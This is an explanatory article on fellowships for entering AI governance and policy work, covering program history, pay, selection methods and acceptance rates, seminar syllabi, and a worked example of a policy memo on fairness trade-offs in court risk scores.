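# Fellowships for entering AI governance and policy work

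## What AI policy fellowships are and where they came from

An AI policy fellowship is a paid, fixed-term post that prepares someone for work on the laws, rules and institutions that govern artificial intelligence (AI). Fellows come from engineering, law, medicine, the social sciences and government. Some spend three months writing a report at a research institute. Others spend a year or two working for a senator, a congressional committee or a federal department while an outside nonprofit pays their salary. The best-known programs are in Washington, DC, and London. They developed over roughly the past decade, following a model that health and science organizations set in the 1970s.

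### Research fellowships and placement fellowships

A research fellowship is a paid, fixed-term post in which a fellow does a supervised research or policy project at the organization that runs it. GovAI, an AI governance think tank with offices in London and Washington, offers a typical one. According to GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track*, each fellow has a supervisor, spends the first two weeks exploring the field, settles on a proposal and then works towards a report, white paper, journal article, op-ed or blog post. Seminars and question sessions with experts run alongside the project.

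Fellows at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a mostly remote think tank, have less say over their subject. IAPS usually fits a fellow into a supervisor's existing line of work and accepts only a few independent proposals, according to its *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027*. It also has an applied track for people who do not want to write a long report. Past fellows have run workshops, helped evaluate grant applications and worked on policy memos, which are short documents that describe a problem and the options for a decision-maker, and recommend one of them.

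In a placement fellowship, a fellow works full time inside a host organization, such as a congressional office, an agency or a think tank. The program chooses, trains and pays the fellow and helps them find a host, which directs their work. The main examples here are two Washington nonprofits. TechCongress places technologists in Congress, and the Horizon Institute for Public Service places people in Congress, agencies and think tanks.

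Because the host sets the agenda, the work may differ from what the fellow had in mind. Victoria Houed applied to TechCongress in 2019 hoping to work on consumer protection, she recalled in Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes*, but she ended up in the office of the Speaker of the House, working on a broadband bill and an antitrust report. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), Horizon co-founder Remco Zwetsloot gave the example of an early fellow who helped run the free COVID test and mask program at the Department of Health and Human Services.

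An intern is usually a student who helps with other people's work for a season. TechCongress fellows, by contrast, do much the same work as regular congressional staff, and even early-career applicants need two years of full-time work or a recent graduate degree. Internships do not count towards the two years, according to TechCongress' *Application & Fellowship Resources*. The distinction between fellowships and internships is less clear at the junior end. Stanford University's student placements in public bodies last only a summer, like internships, but can involve the work of regular staff. Allison Jia, for example, worked with a Senate committee's team on the final text of a bill on the government's use of AI, as she describes in Stanford HAI's *Tech Ethics Policy*.

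A fellowship is shorter than a degree, which usually costs the student money and ends in a credential. Fellows earn money and leave with contacts and a publication or a record of work. Many already have a graduate degree.

A fellowship differs from an ordinary job mainly in purpose. An employer hires because it needs the work done, and it usually hopes the person will stay. A fellowship has an end date, and its organizers care at least as much about what the fellow does next as about the work. TechCongress tells applicants that fellows rarely get a bill passed and that it judges success more by what they learn and whether they find out where they want to work. IAPS describes its fellowship as talent development.

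### Who makes AI policy, and why the jobs are hard to enter

In the United States, Congress passes laws and oversees the executive branch, and its members depend on staff who research issues, draft bills and prepare hearings. Federal agencies write, carry out and enforce policy. Think tanks supply both with research and analysis. AI companies have policy teams that deal with governments and help write the companies' internal safety rules. Newcomers to AI policy therefore look for jobs in four rather different kinds of organization, and they commonly face three obstacles.

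Federal hiring takes time because an agency normally has to advertise a post, rate the applicants under civil-service rules and, for some work, wait for a security clearance. Fellowships are not obviously faster. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* reproduces Horizon's call for 2027, which had a deadline of August 30, 2026. Training runs from January to March 2027, matching with hosts takes place in April and May, and most fellows start in the summer, so the process takes most of a year. The training is remote and part-time, however, so candidates can keep their jobs or finish their degrees. Horizon also has a separate AI Rapid Response Fellowship for experienced professionals whom executive-branch offices could use immediately.

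Zwetsloot said in 2023 that Horizon's salaries, then $105,000 for most fellows and $70,000 for junior ones, were far below what the private sector would offer. He did not want to raise them closer to that level. He argued that a program that hopes its fellows will stay in public service has to select people who will accept public-sector salaries in the long run, and that very generous pay would attract people who won't.

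Zwetsloot had finished a doctorate in political science and worked briefly as a contractor at OpenAI before he joined the team that launched the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. In 2019 he was helping to recruit its staff. Many applicants knew the technology very well but had never worked in policy, and he found them "really risky to hire". It was often easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI. He tried to advise the technical applicants and refer them to other organizations, but he knew of few programs that would take them. He traces the idea for the fellowship to that experience.

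These applicants lacked, among other things, an understanding of how Congress works. Houed told Roll Call that she had arrived there knowing only what was in the news and had assumed that the loudest members held the power. She learned that leadership posts, committee seats and length of service mattered more than good ideas. An engineer cannot easily learn this from outside, and an office with a handful of staff has little time to teach it.

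The talent-shortage argument for fellowships comes from experiences like Zwetsloot's. To keep up with AI, governments need people who understand it. Such people exist, and some would accept lower pay, but employers turn them down because a bad hire is costly and the applicants have no track record in policy. If an outside organization trains and pays them for a year, the host risks very little and the fellow builds that track record. Zwetsloot partly accepted a comparison with a dating app, in that the two sides want each other but keep failing to meet.

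The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Zwetsloot's account is one man's memory of hiring at one think tank, and he now runs a program based on it. His own remark about policy people also weakens the argument, because if it is easier to teach them the basics of AI, bringing in technologists is only one answer to the shortage. GovAI currently lists a course, the U.S. AI Policy Program, that trains people who already work in government and think tanks, for five hours a week over twelve weeks. A course this short may be an adequate substitute for years of technical work for a staffer who has to follow a hearing on AI, but probably not for one who has to judge a company's safety tests.

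The shortage may exist because agencies have no vacancies or cannot pay enough to keep engineers, rather than because of a failure to match people with jobs. If so, a fellowship gives an agency a free employee for a year or two, and then the shortage returns. Zwetsloot granted much of this. He called fellowships too small to meet the need and said that government needed permanent in-house capacity.

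### From health fellows to AI fellows

The model is much older than the current interest in AI. In the 1970s the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation began bringing health professionals to Washington to work in Congress, and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) began doing the same with scientists. Travis Moore, who had worked for a Democratic member of the House for six years, based TechCongress on the foundation's design. He had been swamped by technology questions and had too few experts to ask. When he tested the idea in 2013 and 2014, people in Washington liked it, but most people he spoke to in the technology industry doubted that anyone would leave a high salary to work in Congress. TechCongress has sent technologists to Congress since 2016, about 140 by early 2026, according to Roll Call.

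GovAI began at Yale University in the same year, according to its *DC Winter Fellowship 2027*. By 2019 it was part of the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a center for research on very long-term risks (GovAI's *About the Center for the Governance of AI* dates from this period). GovAI is now an independent think tank. Its fellowships gave people new to the field a project and a supervisor for three months. The format was well established by the time of GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2024* and has changed little since.

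The program that became Horizon started at Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna and renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. The foundation was already the main funder of CSET. Zwetsloot had never run a nonprofit and had no legal entity for one, so Open Philanthropy agreed to incubate his fellowship as a trial and put almost $3 million into the class of 2022. Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship* reports that all 15 finalists in the first round found a host. The same announcement named the AAAS fellowships and TechCongress as comparable programs. The new fellowship differed from them by focusing on AI and biotechnology, and on people who cared about the long-term effects of both. Horizon then became a separate organization and spent $2.66 million in its first year. Critics have objected to its ties with Open Philanthropy, but Zwetsloot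 says that he ran the project independently from the start.

In Europe, the EU Tech Policy Fellowship was a forerunner of today's Talos Fellowship. *Applications for the EU Tech Policy Fellowship* describes an eight-week course and a week in Brussels, followed for some fellows by a four-to-six-month think tank placement paying €2,000 a month.

AI policy fellowships have grown quickly but unevenly since the start of 2025. In April 2025, the Horizon Institute for Public Service launched a part-time, remote Career Accelerator, with mentoring and grants of up to $100,000 for people moving into AI policy. Its early 2026 job advertisement, *Program Director (Career Accelerator)*, lists a second cohort of 45 people and a target of 100 to 150 a year. GovAI opened a Washington fellowship for 2025–26. This was apparently its first there, since GovAI's *DC Fellowship 2025/26* refers applicants only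 to the work of earlier UK cohorts. GovAI now plans to have about 20 fellows at a time in Washington. IAPS expects to take up to 45 fellows for spring 2027.

TechCongress has found expansion harder. It placed 14 fellows in 2025 and aimed to recruit 20 for 2026 (TechCongress, 2025), but 16 started. The closest thing to a census of the wider field is Christopher Clay's analysis of more than 600 profiles of current and former fellows from nine programs. Some of these are technical AI safety programs, so the number of policy fellows is smaller.

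Pay has risen too. Horizon's standard salary went from $105,000 in 2023 to $130,000 for 2027, and it added a senior grade at $190,000 or more. IAPS paid $15,000 or $22,000 in summer 2026, according to a listing at Rutgers, and will pay $18,000 or $24,000 in spring 2027. The early-career stipend at TechCongress was equivalent to $73,500 a year in 2026, and TechCongress' *The Congressional Innovation Fellowship* lists it at $78,000 for 2027.

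### Current programs

The table below shows the terms for 2027 fellowships as of October 2026. One row covers the American Physical Society's congressional fellowship, a general science program that is already under way. Its terms come from Illinois Physics' *Now Open*. The figure for TechCongress's senior fellows comes from a 2026 TechCongress job listing.

Fellowship pay differs less by the month than in total, because some totals cover a year and others three months. A junior Horizon fellow and an early-career TechCongress fellow both earn $6,500 a month. GovAI's Washington fellows get $7,000, and IAPS's get $6,000, or $7,000 if they work from its Washington or London office. The fellowships differ more in financial security, since a research fellow has about twelve weeks of income and then needs something else. That may be why more than half of the last IAPS cohort extended their stay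 by four to twelve weeks.

| Program | Host | Length | Place | Pay | Main output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon, junior fellow | Think tank | 6 months, renewable once | Washington | $78,000 a year | Research support, short publications, events |
| Horizon, fellow | Agency, congressional office or think tank | 12 months, renewable once | Washington | $130,000 a year | Staff work for the host, or policy research |
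| Horizon, senior fellow | Agency, congressional office or think tank | 12 months, renewable once | Washington | $190,000 a year or more | Leading projects, advising senior officials |
| TechCongress, early career | Member of Congress or committee | January to October 2027, plus an optional two weeks | Washington | $78,000 a year, pro rata | Research, draft bills, hearings |
| TechCongress, senior | Member of Congress or committee | January to December 2027, plus an optional month | Washington | $100,600 a year | Research, draft bills, hearings |
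| American Physical Society | Congress | September 2026 to August 2027 | Washington | $88,992 | Scientific advice to policymakers and their staff |
| GovAI, winter research track | GovAI | 3 months | London | £12,000 | Report, article, op-ed or blog post |
| GovAI, Washington winter fellowship | GovAI | 3 months | Washington | $21,000 | Report, article, op-ed or blog post on US policy |
| GovAI, summer applied track | GovAI | 3 months | London | Not in GovAI's list of openings | A non-research project for GovAI or a partner |
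| IAPS, research and applied tracks | IAPS or a partner organization | 3 months | Washington, London or remote | $18,000, or $24,000 for senior fellows; $3,000 more in Washington or London | Policy report (research), or workshops and memos (applied) |

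## How applicants are selected

AI policy fellowships attract far more applicants than they can take, so most select in stages. They start with steps that take little work per applicant and keep the more demanding ones for a shortlist. GovAI's process for its summer 2026 fellowship in London is an example.

### One application to GovAI

GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track* sets no degree requirement and lists four criteria. GovAI looks for clear, well-reasoned work, some relevant expertise, and judgement about which research directions matter and which are feasible. The fourth criterion, "team fit", covers openness to feedback, comfort in expressing uncertainty and a serious interest in a career in AI governance.

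The analyst begins with a written application. From it, GovAI gets a fair idea of her expertise and her reasons for applying, but little idea of her judgement. The application used to be decent evidence of writing ability too, but good prose counts for less now that a chatbot can write a competent statement for anyone. She spends perhaps an evening on this stage, unpaid.

If she gets through, she takes an automated assessment of about 20 minutes. The summer call did not specify what it measured, but GovAI describes the winter 2027 assessment as a test of abstract reasoning. Such a test is cheap to run and scores every candidate the same way, but it doesn't measure her knowledge of AI or government, and she may be less practised at these puzzles than a recent graduate.

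The next stage, in January, is a paid work test that she does remotely. The program grades her on a sample of the job's real tasks, which for a research post might include criticizing an argument or writing a short policy memo. This is the best evidence GovAI gets of how she thinks about a problem she did not choose. The test probably also takes more of her time than any other stage, so the payment matters, especially to someone with children or a second job. Its weakness is that nobody watches her do it. If she uses an AI system, the test partly measures how well she uses it, which may be a useful skill in the job but is different from thinking through the problem herself.

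An interview, also remote, follows in February. The interviewer can ask why the applicant recommended one option over another and what would change her mind. Her answers also help show whether the work was her own. GovAI sends its decisions in March for a start on June 8. For winter 2027, it has added reference checks to the interview round. Applicants for non-research projects go through the same stages, according to GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Applied Track*, but GovAI judges their work by the standards of their own field, such as communications or event management.

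### What Horizon and IAPS look for

Horizon assesses applicants through written questions, interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test. It plans to make most of its 2027 offers by the end of November 2026. Horizon values attitude, abilities and knowledge over formal credentials, according to the call for applications that Binghamton University reproduces. Competitive candidates usually know a technology well, whether from a job, coursework, research, policy writing or serious independent study. They don't need policy experience. Students can apply if they graduate by summer 2027, according to Rutgers.

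Experience affects which posts are open to a Horizon applicant. Junior fellows, who typically have less than three years of full-time work and no doctorate, can go only to think tanks. The standard level typically requires three years of relevant work or a doctorate, and the senior level twelve years, including extensive leadership experience. Horizon asks for an interest in public service most explicitly in its Career Accelerator, which has no minimum education or work experience requirements. La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026) lists passion for public service first among the qualities sought in applicants.

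IAPS puts less weight on technical depth and looks mainly for good judgement and an aptitude for understanding the implications of AI. It expects no technical expertise, but it wants applicants to be fluent in the AI topics it works on. Research skill and government experience are advantages. After the initial application, candidates do a written task and a short recorded interview, and finally a live interview. Even then, a mentor can decline to work with a particular fellow.

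The result is an unusually mixed group. IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* lists 28 people, ten of them senior fellows. They include Randy Chang, who was in his second year at the University of North Carolina, and Yvette Bourcicot, who had led teams that made personnel policy for 1.4 million soldiers and civilians at the US Army. IAPS presumably compared each with people at a similar career stage rather than holding both to the same standard. Nine of the 28 had studied at Harvard, Oxford, Princeton or Yale, so elite degrees are still common in a cohort chosen without formal requirements, though that may reflect who applied as much as whom IAPS preferred.

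### Citizenship, visas and security clearances

Rules about work authorization and location exclude some applicants before anyone reads their answers. According to Rutgers, Horizon takes only people who can legally work in the US and are willing to live in or near Washington. GovAI's Washington fellowship also requires the right to work in the US, and GovAI does not sponsor visas for it. IAPS does not sponsor work visas for the US or the UK, but it can hire remote fellows in many countries. Remote fellows must still attend the first two weeks in Washington. IAPS gives them an invitation letter, but they must get the visa themselves. GovAI's London fellowship is easier for applicants who need a work visa, because GovAI can sponsor a three-month visa.

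Some US posts are closed to non-citizens who have the right to work in the country. Security clearances are, with rare exceptions, available only to US citizens, so most non-citizens cannot take defense and intelligence posts that involve classified material or do some committee work in Congress. Think tanks are generally the hosts most open to non-citizens because much of their work uses public information.

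Citizenship can limit which placements are open to a fellow. In the Knauss Fellowship, a federal marine-policy program, foreign nationals may have up to 50% fewer positions to choose from, and permanent residents and dual citizens up to 30% fewer, according to Sea Grant's *Knauss 2026 Fellowship Key Talking Points for Applicants* (2024). Foreign nationals may also have limited access to federal networks, a federal employee must keep them in sight in federal buildings, and agencies cannot hire them directly after the fellowship. Most Knauss positions require at least a background investigation for a position of public trust, with detailed questions about the fellow's personal history. The reductions could well be larger in AI policy, where hosts include the Department of War and the defense research agency DARPA.

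### How many people apply

The number of applicants has risen much faster than the number of places. GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) records 670 applicants for its three-month fellowships in 2023 and 9,700 in 2024. GovAI hosted 36 fellows in 2024, up 50% from an implied 24 in 2023. IAPS's *2025 Year in Review* (2025) reports 29 fellows from more than 5,600 applicants. Tech Policy Press, which covers technology and democracy, chose nine people from over 800 for a reporting and commentary fellowship (*Fellowship Program 2025*).

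Two other figures are less reliable. Pivotal, which runs an AI safety research fellowship, estimates its own acceptance rate in *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?* and puts many similar programs between 1% and 5%. The figure for ERA, an eight-week program in Cambridge, England, on catastrophic risks from AI, comes from a rejected applicant's comment on its announcement.

| Program | Year | Applicants | Places | Acceptance rate |
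|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI | 2023 | 670 | 24 | 3.6% |
| GovAI | 2024 | 9,700 | 36 | 0.4% |
| IAPS | 2025 | Over 5,600 | 29 | 0.5% |
| Tech Policy Press | 2025 | Over 800 | 9 | 1.1% |
| ERA (unofficial) | Winter 2026 | Over 3,000 | 30 | 1% |
| Pivotal (own estimate) | Undated | Not given | Not given | 3.5% |

GovAI had 269 applicants for each place in 2024. This ratio is approximate because GovAI counts by calendar year, and fellows who start in January applied the year before. If GovAI had used its current three rounds and each had passed the same share of candidates, that share would have been about 15%. Some 1,500 people would have taken the work test and about 230 would have had an interview, for 36 places. GovAI would have had to pay for all 1,500 work tests, so the first round, which consists of the written application and a short automated test, probably passed a much smaller share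 than that.

Applying takes a lot of unpaid time. If the 9,700 applicants spent an average of two hours each on the first stage, they spent 19,400 hours in total, more than the 17,280 hours that 36 fellows work in a twelve-week fellowship at 40 hours a week.

Pivotal argues that low acceptance rates should not discourage people from applying. Its calculator compares the time an application takes with the value of a place multiplied by the chance of getting one, and a good candidate's chance may be well above the average. This is reasonable advice, though Pivotal was seeking applicants when it gave it. A low rate also partly reflects how widely a program advertises. For example, Opportunities for Africans reposted the IAPS call for 2026, and such a repost can bring in thousands of applications without making the competition much stronger. The calculation looks less favorable for someone who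 is already applying to as many programs as they can manage, since each new application replaces another.

Some rejected applicants are good. In *AI strategy career pipeline*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, someone from GovAI wrote that it was already rejecting people who seemed really promising. At the time, GovAI accepted roughly 5% of applicants for its summer fellowship.

### How well the tests predict performance

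Psychologists measure the validity of a selection method by the correlation between candidates' scores and their later performance, usually as rated by their supervisors. A correlation of 0 means the method is useless, and 1 means it predicts perfectly. In their classic summary, *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (1998), Frank Schmidt and John Hunter put work samples at 0.54, and both structured interviews and tests of general mental ability at 0.51. In a structured interview, every candidate gets the same questions and the interviewer scores the answers against a fixed scale. Schmidt and Hunter put unstructured interviews at 0.38, reference checks at 0.26 and years of education at 0.10.

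Those numbers now look too high. Employers can measure performance only among the people they hired, whose scores tend to be similar, and this makes the raw correlation between scores and performance smaller than it would be among all applicants. Researchers therefore adjust it upwards. Sackett, Zhang, Berry and Lievens argued in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022) that many of the adjustments had been too large. They put structured interviews first, at 0.42, with work samples at 0.33 and cognitive tests at 0.31. Unstructured interviews fell to 0.19.

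These results broadly support what the fellowships do. A work test plus an interview should predict performance better than ranking applicants by their degrees, if the interview is structured. But 0.33 is a modest correlation when a program has to choose 36 people from 9,700. Suppose that GovAI ranked everyone by one score that had this correlation with performance, and that both were normally distributed. The ranking would separate strong applicants from weak ones quite well, but the order near the cut-off would be close to random. The person in 100th place would perform better than the person in 36th place about 46% of the time.

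Even these figures may not carry over to policy fellowships. Schmidt and Hunter noted that work samples suit applicants who already know the job, and many fellowship applicants do not. A memo test may favor someone who has written memos before over someone who would write better ones after a month's training. GovAI tries to allow for this by looking for signs that a candidate could develop the skills it wants, but potential is much harder to judge than finished work.

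The outcome is different too. Supervisors' ratings might adequately measure performance during the fellowship, but programs care at least as much about what fellows do in the following years. A program could compare alumni's old test scores with their later careers, but it would learn only about the few people it had accepted, and their good careers may result more from selection than from the fellowship.

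### Who enters the pool

Even a fair selection process can choose only among people who apply, and news of these programs spreads partly through a fairly small community. Pivotal and ERA have both advertised on forums linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. Many of its donors and members prioritize catastrophic risks from AI. Regular readers of these forums hear about deadlines early and pick up vocabulary and arguments that make them seem fluent in the subject when they apply. This would help them even if selectors had no preference for members of the movement. Critics go further and claim that the programs screen applicants for ideology.

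People who have already held a fellowship have similar advantages. They know what a work test looks like and have referees whose names the selectors recognize. At least five of the 28 IAPS fellows in 2026 had been through another program on AI safety or governance. In Clay's analysis, over 10% of fellows did another fellowship after their first, which Clay thought inefficient. A second fellowship may help someone who needs more than three months to find a job, but it leaves fewer places for newcomers.

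The selection format can also exclude people. The rejected ERA applicant failed at the recorded video interview, a format they were not used to. Sackett and his colleagues also noted that cognitive tests in the US produce larger average score gaps between Black and white candidates than structured interviews do. GovAI uses its reasoning test early, when the pool is largest, so any such gap would affect which applicants get to show their work.

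Programs try to widen the pool of applicants. Horizon advertises through university careers offices and urges people who doubt their qualifications to apply anyway. GovAI says it wants a range of political backgrounds in its Washington fellowship and welcomes promising undergraduates. GovAI's 2024 applicants included more mid-career and late-career people. But when more people apply, programs have to rely more on quick tests and application forms, where coaching and familiarity with the field may help most.

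Moving to Washington is a more practical barrier. Horizon pays up to $3,000 towards relocation, which covers a move but does little for a fellow whose partner would have to give up a job. GovAI pays for travel to Washington and may make other arrangements if the stipend is too low for someone to take part. It can also offer part-time places, but mainly to people who already work in the city. IAPS lets fellows work from home after the first two weeks, which removes most of the problem, but those who do miss the daily contact with other fellows that its Washington participants value most.

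## What the seminars teach

Technologists who enter a placement fellowship usually know AI better than they know government, while the reverse is true of many congressional staffers. Horizon designed its training for technologists and GovAI designed its U.S. AI Policy Program for working policy staff, so the two courses share little content.

Horizon's training lasts about ten weeks and covers the mechanics of the federal government, policy analysis and memo writing, according to Binghamton University. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that fellows learn who the players are and how to be effective among them, partly from guest speakers with long experience in policy. The training, which also prepares fellows to search for a host, ends with a weekend in Washington where they meet dozens of experts. Horizon's Career Accelerator puts more emphasis on finding a position, with four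 to six weeks of optional modules that include networking in Washington and application tactics, according to the La Follette School.

In GovAI's course, participants spend three hours a week on readings or podcasts and two hours in an evening discussion, in Washington or online. They start with how developers build general-purpose AI and what energy, chips and data centers it needs. Later topics are its effects on economic growth and national security, the rules companies set for themselves, and federal, state and foreign regulation. Past guests include White House science staff, former employees of AI companies and people who helped draft AI bills. Because many participants are government employees, GovAI plans to keep the dinner it serves at or below $20 a head and tells them to check with their ethics office first.

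### AI systems and institutions

Seminars differ most in how much they teach about the technology. AISST (2025), Harvard's AI safety student group, assigns the first twelve and a half minutes of a video on neural networks, plus short readings on chips and the pace of progress. *ILINA 4.0. Seminar Schedule & Syllabus* (Abungu), a twelve-week introduction to AI safety governance, starts with two videos on how computers work. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Persily, Reich and colleagues, 2025), a ten-week Stanford course, goes further, covering gradient descent, the method for adjusting a neural network to reduce its errors.

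The Stanford course also has the most demanding technical exercise. Students choose a capability such as deception or persuasion, identify a risk that matters for policy and criticize the existing tests for it. They then design a better test, with a dataset, a scoring method and a plan for how regulators would use it. They write this up in 8 to 15 pages and can earn extra credit by trying the test on a few models. A technical fellow in an agency might well have to do similar work.

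Readings are less useful for learning how institutions work. Lessons like Houed's about who holds power in Congress usually come from someone who has worked there, which is why so many programs invite practitioners. Brown University's *AI Policy Summer School seeks to build pipeline of AI experts* describes a summer school where the computer scientist Serena Booth spent time on the first day going through the administration's current activity and various bills in Congress.

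A natural follow-up is to work out which committee handles one of those bills, who could block it and which agency would enforce it. BlueDot Impact's *Frontier AI Governance*, a free 40-hour online course, has a mapping exercise in its unit on power and dependencies.

### Memos, bills and briefings

Most courses teach policy writing by assigning a memo addressed to a particular reader. The Stanford students write theirs in groups of up to three. They may use AI tools if they disclose how, but they fail the course if the memo includes anything the AI made up. In an AI law course that LLRX describes, students brief a hypothetical legislator. Aalborg University's *AI Governance and Ethics* (2026) assigns a brief of 2,000 to 3,000 words for Denmark's digitization minister, far longer than a politician is likely to read. In Uhl's University of Chicago course, *The Ethics and Governance of Artificial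 Intelligence* (2025), students review each other's drafts.

Abungu teaches participants to read legislation by assigning parts of the EU AI Act in the original. They read Article 11, on technical documentation, together with Annex IV, which lists what the documentation must contain. The article means little without the annex, and many laws work this way. Abungu tells participants to read a text themselves before asking an AI system to summarize it. The instructor of Columbia University's *AI* (2025), a course for policymakers, marks which readings to read in full and which to skim, and calls skimming an important skill.

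Oral briefing gets less space, although GovAI's course ends with an interview-style exam. ML Winter School's *Writing Policy Briefs Workshop* includes a useful drill for media interviews. Participants pick one to three key points, guess the difficult questions and rehearse with a colleague. Broadcasters may use only 30 to 45 seconds of a ten-minute interview, and a fellow briefing a senator between meetings may not have much longer.

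Judging what is politically possible seems to be the hardest skill to teach in a seminar. Uhl's workshop covers how to fit recommendations to the constraints on government, but students get no feedback from a real vote. Instructors could remedy this by having students predict, before a committee meets, who will support an amendment and why.

### From a theorem to a one-page memo

Suppose a fellow works for a senator whose committee will vote on a bill on Thursday. Section 4 of the bill requires any risk score that federal courts use to be "equally accurate" for every racial group. The fellow knows a relevant result from a paper on the Stanford reading list, *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) by Kleinberg and colleagues.

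Kleinberg and colleagues considered three conditions, which the fellow applies to rearrest. A given score should mean the same chance of rearrest in every group. The average score of people who will be rearrested should be the same in every group, and so should the average score of people who will not. They proved that no score can meet all three unless it predicts perfectly or the groups have the same rearrest rate.

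The fellow checks this with an example. Two groups have 1,000 people each, and 400 people in the first group and 200 in the second will be rearrested. In both groups, 60% of the people the score labels high-risk will be rearrested, as will 10% of those it labels low-risk. To match the totals, the score must label 600 people high-risk in the first group and 200 in the second. Among people who will not be rearrested, 40% are therefore labeled high-risk in the first group (240 of 600), compared with 10% in the second (80 of 800).

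The memo might look like this:

> To: The Senator
>
> Subject: Section 4 of the court risk score bill (vote on Thursday)
>
> We recommend asking the sponsor to rewrite section 4 before you support the bill.
>
> Section 4 requires scores to be "equally accurate" for every racial group. This could mean that a high-risk label stands for the same chance of rearrest in every group, or that the score makes each kind of mistake equally often in every group. When rearrest rates differ, no realistic score can do both. For example, 60% of people with a high-risk label might be rearrested in each of two groups. The score could still give that label to 40% of the people in one group who would not be rearrested, and to only 10% in the other.
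>
> You have three options:
>
> 1. Keep the text. Judges would have to decide what it means, probably after long lawsuits.
> 2. Choose one meaning. The law would be clear, but either choice would probably lose the bill some supporters.
> 3. Require courts to publish both measures for each group and explain their choice of score. This would not settle what is fair, but Congress could later use the figures to set a standard.
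>
> Option 3 is the best choice because it is the most likely to pass. We have drafted the text but have not yet shown it to the sponsor's staff.
>
> Rearrest figures partly reflect where police patrol, so they are an imperfect measure of crime.

The fellow has cut the proof, the average scores and most of the arithmetic because the senator can decide without them, but keeps them in notes in case someone asks where the 40% comes from. The memo covers the theorem's exceptions only with the phrases "when rearrest rates differ" and "no realistic score", and its claim is still accurate. A simpler memo might claim that mathematicians had proved fair algorithms impossible, which is false.

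The fellow has also added material that is not in the paper. The recommendation comes first because the senator may read no further. The options turn a mathematical result into something a committee can vote on, and the fellow had to read the bill closely to write them. The estimate of what can pass, which would come from talking to other offices, is the least certain claim in the memo and may well matter most to the senator. The warning about police patrols makes the memo longer, but without it the figures would look more reliable than they are.

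### Do the syllabi favor catastrophic risks?

Critics of the field say it pays too much attention to long-term risks and too little to current harms. When The Chronicle of Philanthropy raised this with Zwetsloot, he replied that Horizon takes no policy positions and does not impart any to fellows. Horizon's training deals mostly with how government works, which leaves less room for a slant than a course on AI risks does. Still, the choice of guest speakers can favor one view even if nobody tells fellows what to think.

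The table compares the reading lists of two seminars. It counts the readings that the Stanford instructors assign and those that Abungu makes mandatory in the nine weeks on governance. It counts each reading once, usually under the subject of its session.

| Subject | Persily and colleagues | Abungu |
|---|---|---|
| How computers and AI work | 5 | 5 |
| Catastrophic risk | No separate session | 3 |
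| Regulation, company rules, audits and liability | 24 | 15 |
| Compute, data, open models and national security | 20 | 3 |
| Bias | 6 | 0 |
| Labor | 7 | 0 |
| Privacy | 6 | 0 |
| Competition between companies | 2 | 0 |
| Copyright, free speech and defamation | 9 | 0 |
| Other subjects | 49 | 0 |
| Total | 128 | 26 |

The objection fails for the Stanford course. The course assigns 21 readings on bias, labor, privacy and competition, and the six on bias total 218 pages for a single 90-minute class. It also covers extreme risks. In the first session, students read *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, alongside *AI as Normal Technology*, which argues for seeing AI as a more ordinary technology. Another Stanford course, listed under political science (Stanford University, 2026), has sessions on labor markets, lobbying and public opinion as well as computing power.

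Abungu's seminar concentrates on catastrophic risks, as Abungu says in the introduction. Privacy comes up mainly as a reason to limit what companies must disclose. Participants also discuss whether people overstate the risks, and the 29 optional readings include a discussion with Arvind Narayanan, a co-author of *AI as Normal Technology*.

MIT's *AI Governance & Liability*, the governance week of an otherwise technical fellowship, is similarly narrow. Two of its five core readings are about computing power and chip exports. Judging by their titles, none of the 33 readings on the full list is mainly about bias, jobs, privacy or competition between companies.

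A course can specialize without being biased, but the charge of bias is stronger when a narrow course has a broad name. AISST's *Introductory AI Policy Fellowship* lists seven questions for spring 2026, on the pace of progress, misuse and misalignment, overall strategies, liability, China, computing power and early government action. None of them mentions bias, privacy or jobs, so a student could easily get the impression that those subjects are marginal to AI policy.

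This matters for the fellowships because such courses prepare some of the people who enter the field. BlueDot Impact, whose course focuses on the most advanced AI systems, lists Horizon and IAPS among the places where its alumni work. Student groups also copy each other's syllabi, so one group's choices can shape what students elsewhere read. The first week of readings at BASIS, another student group, has the same four items as an earlier edition of AISST's list.

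Some of the groups have broadened their courses. AISST's week on risks used to concentrate on catastrophes and the dangers of more autonomous systems, but the summer 2025 edition added six pages on labor markets, the global AI divide and market concentration. At Brown, BAIST (2025) said its program focused on "safety and catastrophic risk prevention". BAIST (2026) instead emphasized safety, regulation and geopolitics, with a session on the Middle East and North Africa. The program still has no dedicated session on bias or on labor.

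A seminar can also teach the disagreement itself. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center describes a course with guests from three camps: people who expect AI to improve life dramatically, people who fear catastrophe, and skeptics who want more attention to existing problems such as bias.

### What participants learn

The programs offer little evidence of learning beyond participants' satisfaction. *Introducing Deep Dive, a 201 AI policy course* announces an eight-session course with two to four hours of reading per session. Its organizers say a pilot showed that their approach works, citing lively discussions, insightful student papers and a positive reception. Good papers are some evidence of skill, but the participants might have written equally good ones before the course. Horizon's Career Accelerator quotes past participants who credit it with their move into policy, but their comments are more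 about confidence, contacts and careers than about knowledge.

GovAI at least tests its participants. To list the program on a résumé, they must attend nine of the twelve sessions, write a short memo or op-ed, and pass the exam. Meeting these requirements shows that someone has reached a standard, but not how much the course helped them reach it, especially since many participants already work in policy.

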